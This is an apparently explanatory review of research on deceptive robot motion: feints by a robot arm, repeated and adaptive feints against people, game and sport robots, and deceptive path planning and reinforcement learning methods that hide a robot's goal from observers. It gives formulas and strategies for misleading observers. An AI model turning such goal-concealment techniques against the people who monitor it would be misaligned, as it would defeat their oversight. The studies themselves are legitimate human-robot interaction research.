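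The experiment closest to an ordinary encounter used HERB, a real two-armed robot. Its right arm, which has seven degrees of freedom, reached for one of two bottles either efficiently or with an exaggerated feint. The planner took less than a second to find either path. 120 people watched the reach up to one of three points, with 20 people for each combination of path and stopping point. The feint made significantly more people guess the wrong bottle (F(1, 117) = 150.81, p < 0.0001).

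Dragan and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their F values are enough to calculate partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, leaving out variation due to other factors. It is about 0.56 for the arm's path, a very large effect. For the on-screen robot, it is about 0.39 when comparing the four paths and 0.33 when comparing strategies.

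Some viewers of the arm explained their answers much as the model would predict, saying that the initial swing would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle. When the arm began to turn towards the real goal, some stayed with their first guess and decided that the robot was adjusting its angle to grasp the decoy, though the model's observer would begin to doubt that the decoy was the goal at this point. A few others guessed correctly from the start for the wrong reasons, such as a mistaken belief about how far the arm could swing.

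Dragan and colleagues also recorded six people reaching deceptively with their own arms. Three exaggerated their movement towards the decoy object, one lined up a hand with it first, and one deceived mostly with the torso. The sixth moved towards the decoy normally, arguing that exaggeration would make an opponent suspicious.

### How people judged the robot

Twelve people aged 20 to 44 then played a game against the robot in person. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the player had to work out which one and take it first. Faster players scored more. In two practice rounds, the robot went directly to one bottle and then the other, so the players had no reason to expect one bottle more than the other. It feinted in the next round, after the experimenters had moved the bottles slightly.

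The players rated the robot from 1 to 7 on four qualities before and after the feint. Dividing each reported t value by the square root of 12 gives a standardised effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The effect size for intelligence is approximate because it comes from the p value.

| Rating | Change after the feint | p | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
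| Good at being an adversary | Rose | < 0.001 | 1.33 |
| Trustworthy | Fell | < 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Engaging | Rose | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| Intelligent | Rose by 0.75 points | 0.11 | About 0.5 |

Only the changes in adversary skill and trust remained significant after a correction for testing four ratings. The article's discussion describes the rise in perceived intelligence as significant, but its analysis does not support this.

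The ratings also have no comparison group. Every player saw two honest rounds followed by a feint, so the ratings could have changed partly because the robot did something different or because the player did badly. A group that played a third honest round would have helped separate these explanations.

Seven players thought the robot had meant to deceive them, and five did not. Two of the five believed that a programmer had designed the movement by hand. The other three attributed the feint to a limitation of the arm, such as a need to stretch in that direction before it could reach the bottle.

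These three players took what Terada and Ito call the design stance towards the robot. Their mistake might help a robot that needs to deceive the same person again, because someone who blames the arm has no reason to look for a trick next time. It also means a study that asks people only whether they felt deceived could miss some people who were deceived.

Trust fell more among players who thought the feint was intentional, but the two groups together had only twelve people, too few for a firm conclusion. One player trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

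### When the observer does not fit the model

The model's observer always chooses one of the candidate goals, however strangely the robot moves. A real person may conclude that the robot is broken or is going somewhere else entirely. Dragan proves in her thesis that, with two goals and the squared-speed cost, a robot planning legible motion can always improve its score by exaggerating more, without limit. A feint uses the same formula with the goals reversed, so its score can also be improved without limit.

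Her solution is to limit the cost of the path to β. She tested seven values of β on 297 people, who watched an on-screen robot move honestly towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure which goal it was. Exaggeration helped up to a limit of 40. Beyond that, it brought no further benefit, and people became less confident and more inclined to think the robot was doing something else. Dragan did not repeat this test with deceptive paths, so the best limit for a feint may be different.

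People also differ in how efficient they expect a robot to be. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) represents this with an *efficiency parameter*, α. An observer with a low α expects nearly perfect efficiency, while one with a high α expects the robot to wander. In the worked example, this amounts to dividing every distance by α. At (−1.5, 2), the probability of the decoy falls from 92 percent to 77 percent if α is 2 and to 56 percent if α is 10. When α was very high in the paper's simulations, the robot stopped feinting and took a shortest path, because an observer who expects random movement learns nothing from a detour.

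Savas and colleagues assume that the robot knows α, although they suggest it could learn the observer's expectations from demonstrations if the observer cooperates, which an opponent is unlikely to do.

The original model also assumes an observer who can see everything. A sideways swing is obvious to someone standing opposite the robot, but much less so to someone beside it. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore plan honest motion for a particular viewpoint. The robot scores its path as it appears from there and exaggerates in a direction the person can see. If something blocks part of the view, the robot exaggerates only in the visible part. The same changes should help a feint, but only if the robot knows where the person it is deceiving is standing.

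A feint also depends on the person paying attention. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) applies this kind of goal inference to honest robots in hallways and, according to its title, human distraction changes the effect of legible motion. A distracted person might miss a feint altogether, or might see the robot move towards the decoy but miss its turn towards the real goal.

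### When the goals are unknown or numerous

The robot and the observer must consider the same set of possible goals. If the observer does not know that the decoy is a possible goal, a swing towards it may just look odd. If the observer considers a third object that the robot has left out, the robot's predictions will be wrong. More possible goals also give the robot more decoys to choose from, and Dragan and colleagues left open how to find the best one quickly.

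Savas and colleagues compared the 2015 method with their own in a scene with four goals, using 240 people recruited online. Their method uses linear programming, a mathematical technique that here finds the best route on the whole map. Participants guessed the robot's most likely goal and its second most likely goal. The linear programming method was not significantly more deceptive than the 2015 method when only first guesses counted. But when a correct second guess also counted as seeing through the feint, the 2015 method became much less deceptive, while the linear programming method became only slightly less so.

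The observer's second guess about the robot's goal matters more when the observer can guard two places than in the bottle game, where a player can grab only one bottle at a time. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the problem to several observers and adapts the exaggerating objective to lead them towards a decoy.

### Obstacles and the limits of an arm

Gradient descent improves the path it starts with, so it can settle on a curve that is better than any similar path but worse than a very different one. Savas and colleagues found that this was a serious weakness when the robot had to move around obstacles. They had 320 people watch part of a route across a nine-by-nine grid and guess which of two goals it led to. The 2015 method revealed the real goal after only 25 percent of the route. Their own method still misled people at the halfway point and caused about twice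 as many wrong guesses overall as the 2015 method.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which Dragan and colleagues designed for smooth, continuous movement in more open scenes. The degrees of freedom in the reported statistics also fit three methods and 240 people better than four methods and 320, so the statistics may contain an error or leave out one of the methods. Still, the result makes sense, because small changes to a direct path are unlikely to find the best feint if it goes round the other side of a wall.

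A real arm also has a limited range of motion and a top speed, and a feint makes its path longer. In the worked example, the robot would need to move 48 percent faster on average to arrive as soon as it would by the direct path. If it cannot, the person being deceived has more time to react. The final dash that most of the volunteers wanted is hardest for a heavy arm, which has to slow down and change direction first.

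The arm's shape also affects what people expect. Dragan and colleagues' cost function describes movement through all of HERB's joints, but a viewer may judge mainly by the hand, the elbow or where the robot seems to be looking. Some viewers expected HERB to move like a person, and others misjudged its reach. Wheeled robots have fewer joints for people to misjudge. *An Adaptive Markov Process for Robot Deception* (2019) studies deceptive motion with a simulated mobile robot.

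## Feints against a person who learns from earlier rounds

A person who plays several rounds against a robot finds out at the end of each round where the robot was really going. If the robot feints the same way every time, the person can learn to expect it. In the experiments described so far with HERB and the on-screen robot, each person saw only one feint.

### Why a repeated feint gives the goal away

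Dragan and colleagues describe repeated deception as a guessing game with two possible goals. The robot can move so that its real goal is obvious, or deceive the person by exaggerating its movement towards the other goal, the decoy. The person can trust the movement and guess the goal it suggests, or distrust it and guess the other one.

| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | Person +1, robot −1 | Person −1, robot +1 |
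| Person distrusts | Person −1, robot +1 | Person +1, robot −1 |

If the robot lies in a fraction p of the rounds, a person who always trusts it is right in 1 − p of them, and one who always distrusts it is right in p. Someone who has noticed how often the robot lies will choose whichever works better. If the robot lies every time, distrust is always right, so the exaggerated path reveals the real goal as clearly as an honest one. If it lies 70 percent of the time, the person can be right 70 percent of the time by always distrusting it. The person is limited to chance only when p is 0.5.

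The order must also be random. A robot that alternates between truth and lies has the right proportion of each, but a person who spots the pattern can guess correctly every time.

An ambiguous path, which stays between the two goals, should also limit the person to guessing correctly 50 percent of the time. Exaggerating the movement toward the wrong goal works better in the first round, because a person who does not expect deception will probably trust the movement. After that, a random mix works better than an ambiguous path only while the person trusts the robot too much.

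A robot that always lies reveals less about its real goal when there are more goals. With three goals and a randomly chosen decoy, a person who knows that the robot is lying can rule out only the decoy, and has a one in two chance of guessing the real goal. The robot can reduce that chance to one in three by telling the truth in a third of the rounds. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* suggests that a robot could stay unpredictable by choosing unexpected decoys or by switching from a decoy to an ambiguous path.

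### Six rounds with the same person

Dragan and colleagues tested repeated deception on 60 people recruited online and kept the answers of the 51 who passed a control question. Each participant watched the on-screen robot move in six different scenes. Each video stopped halfway along the path, and the participant guessed the goal and rated their confidence. They then saw the rest of the movement, so they could learn from their mistakes.

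Each participant saw the robot exaggerate towards the decoy in every round, take an ambiguous path in every round, or follow a mixed strategy. In the mixed strategy, the robot lied in the first round, when people would not expect it, and then lied or told the truth with equal probability. The resulting sequence had lies in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and the truth in rounds 3 and 5.

| Strategy | First round | Last round | All six rounds |
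|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | Deceived everyone | Much less deceptive than at first | Deceived people least often |
| Ambiguous | Deceived about 40 percent | Significantly more deceptive than exaggerating | Deceived people about half the time |
| Mixed | Deceived everyone | People still tended to guess the decoy | Deceived people most often |

Over all six rounds, the mixed strategy caused significantly more wrong guesses than exaggerating (p < 0.0001) or staying ambiguous (p < 0.001). Exaggerating and staying ambiguous did not differ significantly overall, because exaggerating worked so well at the start. Dragan and colleagues think more participants or rounds would have revealed a difference.

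The mixed strategy worked because people kept believing the robot. They made fewer mistakes in the two honest rounds, which probably made the later lies more convincing. But the robot lied in four of the six rounds, so a participant who distrusted it from the start would have been right two times in three. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds people would trust the robot only half the time, and the mixed strategy would then deceive no more often than the ambiguous one. Exaggeration lost its effect within the six rounds, but the experiment was too short to show how long the mixed strategy would keep its advantage.

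### Choosing the next feint from past errors

A fixed random mix takes no account of how a particular person guesses. Ayub and colleagues developed an algorithm that adapts its choice of trajectory to the person over repeated rounds. They based it on a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results are partly uncertain. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, define such a process by five parts:

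- The *states* are the situations the robot can be in.
- The *actions* are the choices open to it.
- The *transition function* gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.
- The *reward* is a number that the robot receives after each action.
- The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

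A simplified example, which is not Ayub and colleagues' formula, shows how past errors can guide the choice. The robot gives each of its four trajectories a starting score of 0.5.

1. The state consists of the four current scores.
2. The action is the next trajectory. The robot picks one with a probability proportional to its score, so each has a 25 percent chance at first.
3. The reward is 1 if the person guesses wrong and 0 if the person guesses right.
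4. The robot updates the score of the trajectory it used by averaging the old score with the reward.

If the robot exaggerates and fools the person, the score for exaggerating rises to 0.75 and the chance of using it again rises to one in three. If the person sees through it the next time, the score falls to 0.375 and the chance falls to one in five. The robot therefore becomes less likely to use a feint that the person has learned to recognise, but can return to it if the other trajectories also stop working.

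Ayub and colleagues compared their adaptive algorithm with random choice in a study with 60 participants, who guessed which of two targets a simulated mobile robot was heading for. The participants played a few practice rounds, in which the robot took the best direct path, and then 20 test rounds. In the first four test rounds, the two methods were about equally deceptive. From the fifth on, the adaptive algorithm caused significantly more wrong guesses. In all of these later rounds except the last, it also scored higher on a second measure, which Ayub and colleagues call confusion.

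The adaptive robot did better by keeping people near chance rather than by fooling them most of the time. Its average error score stayed between 0.47 and 0.57, where 0.5 is the reference value, and was significantly above 0.5 only in the first round. An even mix of truth and lies should do as well as the adaptive robot against someone who has learned how often the robot lies. Choosing trajectories at random may have done worse because it does not necessarily produce an even mix. If most of the trajectories suggest the decoy, a person can do better than chance by guessing the opposite.

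After 20 rounds with the adaptive algorithm, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 6.8 |
| Entertainment | 6.1 |
| Deception | 4.8 |
| Trust | 2.2 |

Ayub and colleagues tested these averages against 3.5 and concluded that trust had fallen and the other three had risen. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, but using it would leave all four averages on the same side. More seriously, they collected ratings only for the adaptive algorithm and only at the end, so people may have enjoyed the game just as much with randomly chosen feints, and they may never have trusted the simulated robot very much. All the participants said that the robot's movement was intentional, whereas only 7 of the 12 players in Dragan and colleagues' bottle game thought so after a single feint. Repetition may make people less likely to mistake a feint for a limitation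 of the robot, though the two studies also used very different robots.

An algorithm that learns from past errors can react only after the person has improved. Cao and colleagues studied this delay in simulation, with a program as the observer. The observer saw about half of the robot's route, predicted which of five goals it led to, then learned the true goal and updated itself. Over 400 rounds, it learned to recognise the routes of planners that kept to a fixed strategy. A planner that adjusted its route after every round also became less deceptive, because it was always responding to an outdated version of the observer.

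The proposed method also estimates how the observer will change. After every second round, it adjusts the robot's starting policy so that the policy will still work after the observer's next updates. This method remained the most deceptive throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. However, the robot received the observer's exact probabilities for all five goals after every round. A person usually reveals only one guess, which gives the robot much less to learn from.

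### Feints in a game of towers

In a fast physical game, a person has to respond to a feint while the robot is still moving. *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, by De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, describes such a game, played on a four-metre by four-metre field with a one-metre tower in each corner. The robot can drive in any direction and tries to knock over a tower. The player wins by capturing all four towers, holding down a button on each for a total of 10 seconds. The player can leave a tower to defend another without losing progress, and can also block the robot's way because the robot avoids collisions.

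The robot decides when to feint with a modified version of Wagner and Arkin's test. It uses their distances from the towers to calculate how much its outcomes depend on the player (interdependence) and how far their interests agree or conflict (correspondence). It feints when interdependence is above 0.6 and correspondence is below −0.6. De Oliveira and colleagues tuned these thresholds by hand to suit average players. The values are impossible under the ranges they print for the two measures, so they probably swapped the ranges by mistake.

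To choose a decoy, the robot calculates two payoffs for each tower. Its own payoff is the player's distance from the tower minus the robot's distance. The player's payoff is 1 divided by the robot's distance plus 1 divided by the player's distance. The robot selects the two towers with the highest payoffs for itself, uses the one with the higher payoff for the player as the decoy, and attacks the other.

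For example, suppose the corners are at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), the player is at (1, 1) and the robot is at (2, 2.5):

| Tower | Player's distance | Robot's distance | Robot's payoff | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.41 | 3.20 | −1.79 | 1.02 |
| (4, 0) | 3.16 | 3.20 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| (4, 4) | 4.24 | 2.50 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| (0, 4) | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The towers at (4, 4) and (0, 4) are best for the robot. The player has more reason to defend (0, 4), so the robot uses it as the decoy. A player who runs there will be four metres from the real target at (4, 4).

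De Oliveira and colleagues programmed two kinds of feint. In the *static* version, the robot plans its whole path in advance and drives at a constant speed. If it starts about midway between the two towers, as in the example, it drives up the middle and turns towards the real target late. Otherwise, it heads for the decoy first. If the player blocks the robot for too long, it gives up the feint and chooses a new target.

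In the *dynamic* version, the robot plans only where it will turn. Its program models the robot as an object with mass, pulled by a force towards that point. When the robot gets there, the program reduces the mass, strengthens the force and slightly raises the speed limit. The robot then turns sharply and accelerates towards the real target.

The 78 participants, mostly aged 18 to 33, included visitors to a science fair. In games of about 90 seconds, one group of 26 faced static feints, another faced dynamic feints and the third faced no feints. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with three statements. The effect size below, Freeman's theta, runs from 0 (no association between group and answer) to 1.

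| Statement | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot did some feints" | 0.51 | Both feinting groups agreed more than the group without feints |
| "I had fun" | 0.22 | Both feinting groups agreed more than the group without feints |
| "The robot wanted to win" | 0.24 | The feinting groups tended to agree more, but the evidence is weaker |

For the last statement, de Oliveira and colleagues report that the static-feint group differed significantly from the group without feints (p = 0.048), while the dynamic-feint group narrowly did not (p = 0.055). These p values seem to be swapped, because the dynamic group had the larger test statistic. The two feint groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three statements.

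Players may have enjoyed the feinting versions more partly because they were harder. Most players beat the robot when it did not feint. Static feints made the wins about even, and dynamic feints let the robot win most games. But players enjoyed both feinting versions about equally, so the balance of wins probably does not explain all of the extra enjoyment.

The robot could feint several times in one game, but it had no model of the individual player and did not change its feints when a player saw through them. De Oliveira and colleagues did not report whether later feints worked less well than earlier ones. Some participants may also have watched others play before their own turn, so even the first feint might not have surprised them.

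### The ice cream robot

The robot in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* uses a series of tricks to delay handing a person an imitation ice cream cone. Its arm holds the cone at the end of a 55-centimetre rod, so small arm movements move the cone a long way. Magnets hold the parts together and let them separate safely in a collision. A sensor tracks the person's hand, and the program predicts where the hand will be 0.15 seconds later.

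The robot performs five tricks, always in the same order:

1. *Bouncing*: the cone hops from side to side in growing semicircles.
2. *Twisting*: the rod rotates the cone away from the approaching hand.
3. *Large arc*: the cone narrowly escapes the hand, then swings away in a wide arc.
4. *Continuous arc*: the cone keeps moving to the opposite side of a circle from the hand. The person tends to follow it round, although reaching straight for it would work better.
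5. *Dancing*: the robot waves the cone in circles out of reach, then finally offers it.

Some of these tricks don't depend on a false belief. The twisting cone can escape just by moving faster than the hand, so the trick may work again on someone who knows exactly what the robot will do. The continuous arc is closer to a feint because it leads the person to choose a poor path, and a person could learn to stop following the cone.

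The results cover 90 people aged 18 to 66. Each received the cone twice, once with the tricks and once without, in random order, and nobody told them beforehand to expect deception. The tricks were short, medium or long, with the short version lasting half as long as the medium one and the long version twice as long. After each handover, participants filled in questionnaires on a seven-point scale. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, and the researchers count 0.14 or more as large.

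| Measure | Change with the tricks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived deception | Rose | 0.52 |
| Pleasure | Rose | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Rose | 0.42 |
| Challenge | Rose | 0.56 |
| Robot's competence | Rose | 0.06 |
| Person's sense of their own competence | Fell | 0.62 |
| Robot's reliability | Fell | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Fell | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Fell | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Fell | 0.15 |
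| Perceived safety | Fell | 0.50 |

People enjoyed the tricks, but their trust and perceived safety fell by about as much as their enjoyment rose. The tricks had the largest effect on people's sense of their own competence. Those who managed to take the cone during the deceptive handover felt no safer than those who did not.

The length of the tricks did not significantly affect the ratings. The amount people would pay for an ice cream from the robot also did not change significantly overall. In the group with the longest tricks, the average rose from $4.59 for the straightforward handover to $9.87 for the deceptive one, but individual answers varied widely.

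The comparison does not isolate the effect of deception, because the tricks also made the handover longer and harder and moved a rod quickly near the person's hand. This could have made people feel less safe even without misdirection. A third condition in which the robot moved similarly without trying to evade the hand would help separate these effects.

Each participant went through the routine only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the tricks stay entertaining. The robot follows a fixed sequence, which a returning customer could learn. The novelty might then wear off, or trust might fall further. A customer who knows the routine might instead feel safer and enjoy it as a performance.

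### Robots in sport

Boxers and table tennis players have good reason to feint, and their opponents see many rounds in a match. In *RoboStriker* (2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues trained humanoid robots to box by having simulated copies compete. Each robot also learned to imitate an average of its own past tactics, which gave its opponent a steadier strategy to train against. Robots that trained only against their opponent's latest tactics tended to adopt and drop the same tactics repeatedly. The full method beat this simpler one in 76 percent of simulated bouts.

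Yin and colleagues looked for boxing moves such as slips (dodging a punch), counters and footwork, but did not report any feints. Their measure of striking efficiency is the share of attempted punches that land with enough force, so a deliberately unfinished punch might count as a failure. They ran the program on two real robots, but not against a human opponent.

In *From Hitter to Player* (2026), a humanoid robot plays table tennis against a person. It tracks its opponent's position and chooses one of nine regions of the table for each shot. This choice would become part of a feint if the robot's swing suggested a different region, but it is not a feint by itself. The robot won three games against the same recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. If they played the games in that order, the player may have been learning to read the robot's shots, though three games are too few to rule out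 chance.

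## Planning and learning methods that conceal a robot's goal

A feint with an arm lasts seconds, but a robot crossing a city may need to hide its destination for the whole journey. Savas and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that hides its destination from people who might attack it. In *deceptive path planning*, the robot looks for a route that avoids obstacles and reaches the real goal while keeping an observer from identifying that goal for as long as possible. Researchers tested most of these methods only on computer programs, though two groups also tested theirs on people.

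### Inferring a goal from the cost of a route

Deceptive path planning reverses *goal recognition*, the task of inferring someone's goal from their actions. A common goal recognition method assumes that people and robots take efficient routes, measured by distance, time or energy. For each candidate goal, Ramirez and Geffner's 2010 version compares the most efficient route that includes all the observed movements with the most efficient route that leaves out at least one of them. The less distance, time or energy the first route takes compared with the second, the more probable the goal.

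Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), use a simpler formula:

Cost difference = cheapest cost from the robot's current position to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most probable. Suppose goal A is 10 units from the start and goal B is 14. The robot is now 6 units from A and 8 from B. The cost difference is −4 for A (6 − 10) and −6 for B (8 − 14), so B is more probable even though the robot is nearer to A.

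Like Dragan and colleagues' formula for feints, this one ignores how the robot reached its current position. A planner can therefore calculate the probability of every goal at every point on the map before the robot sets out. Masters and Sardina assume that the observer knows the map, the start and the possible goals, initially considers the goals equally likely, and does not expect to be deceived.

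### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a step *truthful* if it leaves the real goal more probable to an observer than any other, and deceptive otherwise. They follow Bell and Whaley in dividing deception into *simulation* (showing the false) and *dissimulation* (hiding the truth). In their model, simulation makes a decoy goal more probable than the real one, and dissimulation leaves the observer unsure. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally probable.

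A robot that stops at its goal eventually reveals it. Masters and Sardina judge a route by how close its final deceptive step, the *last deceptive point*, is to the real goal, because a robot could otherwise improve its score by driving in circles.

Within a certain distance of the real goal, every step is truthful. For a single decoy, the formula for this distance is:

β = (c + a − b) / 2

Here a is the lowest cost from the start to the real goal, b is the lowest cost from the start to the decoy, and c is the lowest cost between the two goals. The formula locates the point between the goals where both are equally probable. If that point is β from the real goal, it is c − β from the decoy. The goals are equally probable when their cost differences are equal, so β − a = (c − β) − b, and solving for β gives the formula.

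Suppose the start is 5 units from each of two goals that are 6 units apart. Then β = (6 + 5 − 5)/2 = 3. On open ground, the robot can drive 4 units straight to the midpoint between the goals, then turn and drive 3 units to the real one. The goals stay equally probable until it turns. This route is 7 units long, 40 percent longer than the direct one. Driving to the decoy first would take 11 units and have the same last deceptive point.

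If the decoy were 7 units from the start, β would fall to 2, and the robot could get closer to its real goal before revealing it. With several decoys, the planner uses the one with the smallest β.

### The cost of a deceptive route

Masters and Sardina compared four strategies:

1. *Simulation*: the robot takes the cheapest route to the decoy and then goes to the real goal.
2. *Simple dissimulation*: it takes the cheapest route to the point given by the formula, then goes to the real goal.
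3. *Biased dissimulation*: it goes to the same point but favours routes that keep it closer to the decoy.
4. *Pruned dissimulation*: it goes to the same point but rejects any truthful step on the way.

The strategies were tested on 50 problems from video game maps, and each problem had three extra goals. A goal recognition program acted as the observer. The last two columns show how many routes were deceptive when the robot had covered 50 and 99 percent of the distance to the area where every step is truthful.

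| Route | Average cost | Extra cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 215.9 | None | 40% | 12% |
| Simulation | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple dissimulation | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| Biased dissimulation | 245.6 | 14% | 72% | 70% |
| Pruned dissimulation | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Pruned dissimulation concealed the goal for as long as simulation did, with about a fifth of the extra path cost. Planning took about 700 times as long as with simple dissimulation, mainly because the program calculated the probabilities during the search. Preparing a map of the probabilities in advance would save most of this time.

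The perfect scores are weak evidence of how the method would work on other observers, because the planner and the observer used the same theory of goal recognition. Masters and Sardina did not test it on people. They point out that a person who sees the robot reach the decoy and drive on will know immediately that the decoy is not its goal. Their observer program would still be deceived, because it uses only the robot's position.

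Savas and colleagues later tested the decoy-first strategy on people alongside their own method. In the scene with two goals, the strategy misled people significantly more often than the shortest route did. In the scene with four goals, it fooled significantly fewer people than their method. There, the decoy-first strategy used the decoy nearest to the real goal, but the shortest route already passed that decoy, so the robot made no detour.

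### Learning to conceal a reward

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies dissimulation to reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards which actions work best. A *reward function* defines the robot's goal by specifying what earns a reward. Liu and colleagues assume that the observer knows all the possible reward functions but not which one is real.

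The robot has a separate *Q-function* for the real goal and for each decoy. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible for that goal. For each goal, the robot adds up how far its actions fell short of the best ones available:

Δ = Σ [Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ the robot could have taken. Δ is 0 if every action was the best one for that goal, and negative otherwise. If the observer initially considers the goals equally likely, the probability of each goal is its exp(Δ) divided by the sum of exp(Δ) over all goals.

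Liu and colleagues propose two ways to choose actions. Their *ambiguity model* considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal, and selects the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. (The printed formula selects the lowest entropy, but their explanation requires the highest.)

For example, suppose a left turn would give a Δ of −2 for the real goal and 0 for the decoy, while driving straight on would give −0.6 for both. After the turn, the observer would assign the decoy a probability of 88 percent, and the entropy would be about 0.53 bits. Driving straight on would leave each goal at 50 percent, with an entropy of 1 bit. Under this model, the robot therefore drives straight on, although the turn would make the observer favour the wrong goal.

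A robot that tried to keep several decoys equally likely could zigzag between them. The model avoids this by excluding a decoy when an action would lead away from it, though it can include that decoy again later.

The *irrationality model* makes the robot seem to have no sensible goal. Its irrationality measure is 1 minus the highest Δ for any goal, so it rises when the robot makes poor progress towards all of them. The robot chooses the action with the highest value of:

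(1 − α) × Q′ + α × irrationality

Q′ is the Q-value for the real goal, rescaled to the range 0 to 1. The weight α also runs from 0 to 1, and the robot is honest when α is 0. In one example with α = 0.3, the robot lingered in a corner of the map, away from both possible destinations.

### Algorithmic and human observers

Liu and colleagues first tested the models on a goal recognition program that did not account for deception, using 40 path-planning maps and 10 Pac-Man maps. The score below is the probability of the most likely decoy minus the probability of the real goal, averaged over the route.

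| Robot | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity model | −0.16 |
| Irrationality model, α = 0.3 | −0.13 |
| Irrationality model, higher α | −0.009 |

The paper gives the higher α as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another. All three deceptive robots scored significantly higher than the honest one, but their scores were still negative, meaning that on average the program assigned the real goal a higher probability than the most likely decoy. The most irrational robot scored close to zero, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the honest robot's. The ambiguity model produced shorter routes than either version of the irrationality model.

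Liu and colleagues then tested the models on 69 people recruited online and told them that the robot might try to hide its destination. Each person saw 38 partial routes, which stopped after 25, 50 or 75 percent of the journey, and estimated how likely each destination was. People were less accurate than the program even when the robot was honest, and after a quarter of the route they did little better than chance.

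The deceptive models hid the goal better with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations and 75 percent of the route visible, people identified the goal slightly more accurately when the robot used the ambiguity model than when it was honest. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference of less than 3 percent to noise. They report no significance tests for the human results.

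Early in the honest robot's routes, people on average considered a decoy more likely than the real goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected the robot to head for a false destination. A warning about deception may therefore cause wrong guesses on its own, so the comparison with an honest robot is essential.

### Learning by trial and error

For path planning, Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-functions with a method that requires the effect of every action to be known in advance. Lewis and Miller found in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) that the ambiguity model worked badly in *model-free* learning, where the robot has to learn by trial and error instead.

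The ambiguity model trains a separate learner for each goal, and each learner mainly explores the direct routes to its own goal. A deceptive route goes through the areas between these routes, where the learners have little experience and their Q-values are inaccurate. As a result, the robot may take a long detour or never reach its goal.

Lewis and Miller made three changes:

- The robot chooses ambiguous actions during training, so it practises on the kind of route it will later use. Its choices are quite random at first and become less so.
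- Every learner learns from every move, whichever learner suggested it.
- Each learner suggests one action, and the robot chooses among these suggestions. The robot can therefore choose from a continuous range of speeds and directions without having to compare every possible action.

With these changes, the robot's routes had 1.1 times the path cost of the best honest routes, compared with 1.6 times for the original model trained by trial and error. The robot also hid its goal from a goal recognition program significantly better than an honest robot did. Lewis and Miller assumed that the observer did not expect deception, and they did not test the robot with people.

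They also simulated a pirate that tried to reach the robot's goal first by always heading for the goal it considered most probable. On the grid maps, the pirate caught their robot in 54.0 percent of runs and an honest robot in 64.5 percent. It caught a robot using the original ambiguity model in 57.1 percent of runs when the robot was given the effects of its actions in advance, but in 79.5 percent when the robot had to learn them. The robot that had to learn did worse than the honest one because its detours gave the pirate time to overtake it.

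Even the improved robot sometimes wasted effort. A detour that makes the real goal seem less probable achieves nothing if the pirate still considers that goal the most probable. Luring the pirate toward a decoy does not help either if the decoy is on the pirate's way to the real goal. The robot could not avoid these mistakes because it did not consider the pirate's position.

### Deceiving on an unfamiliar map

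Lewis and Miller's robot has to be retrained for a new map. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks that work on new maps without retraining. They represent each map as a graph whose links connect neighbouring places. In the main tests, the robot sees only places up to four links away. For each of these places, the network receives the distances to the real goal and the decoy, the time left, and whether the robot has already been there.

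They trained one network to exaggerate towards the decoy and another to stay ambiguous, using just six small grids. The robot earns a bonus for deception the first time it visits a place, but loses all its bonuses if it reaches the real goal too late. For ambiguity, the bonus for each decoy is:

1 − |distance to decoy − distance to real goal| / distance between the two goals

In the example with two goals 6 units apart, this is 1 at the halfway point and 0 at the decoy.

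A limit on the number of steps controls how deceptive the robot is. It takes a shortest route when it has no spare steps, and makes increasingly deceptive detours with 30, 60 or 90 spare steps. In tests on new grids, Fatemi and colleagues allowed routes up to 50 percent longer than the shortest. The networks also worked in a simulated forest without further training.

The robot needs less knowledge of the map than earlier planners did, but not all of its information is local. On the grids, the network received the length of the shortest route to each goal, which can depend on obstacles far outside the robot's view. In the forest, it used straight-line distances. Fatemi and colleagues trained the exaggerating network using Savas and colleagues' observer model and did not test it with people. They show example routes and training results, but do not report how often an observer guessed wrong.

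### Deceiving within a time limit

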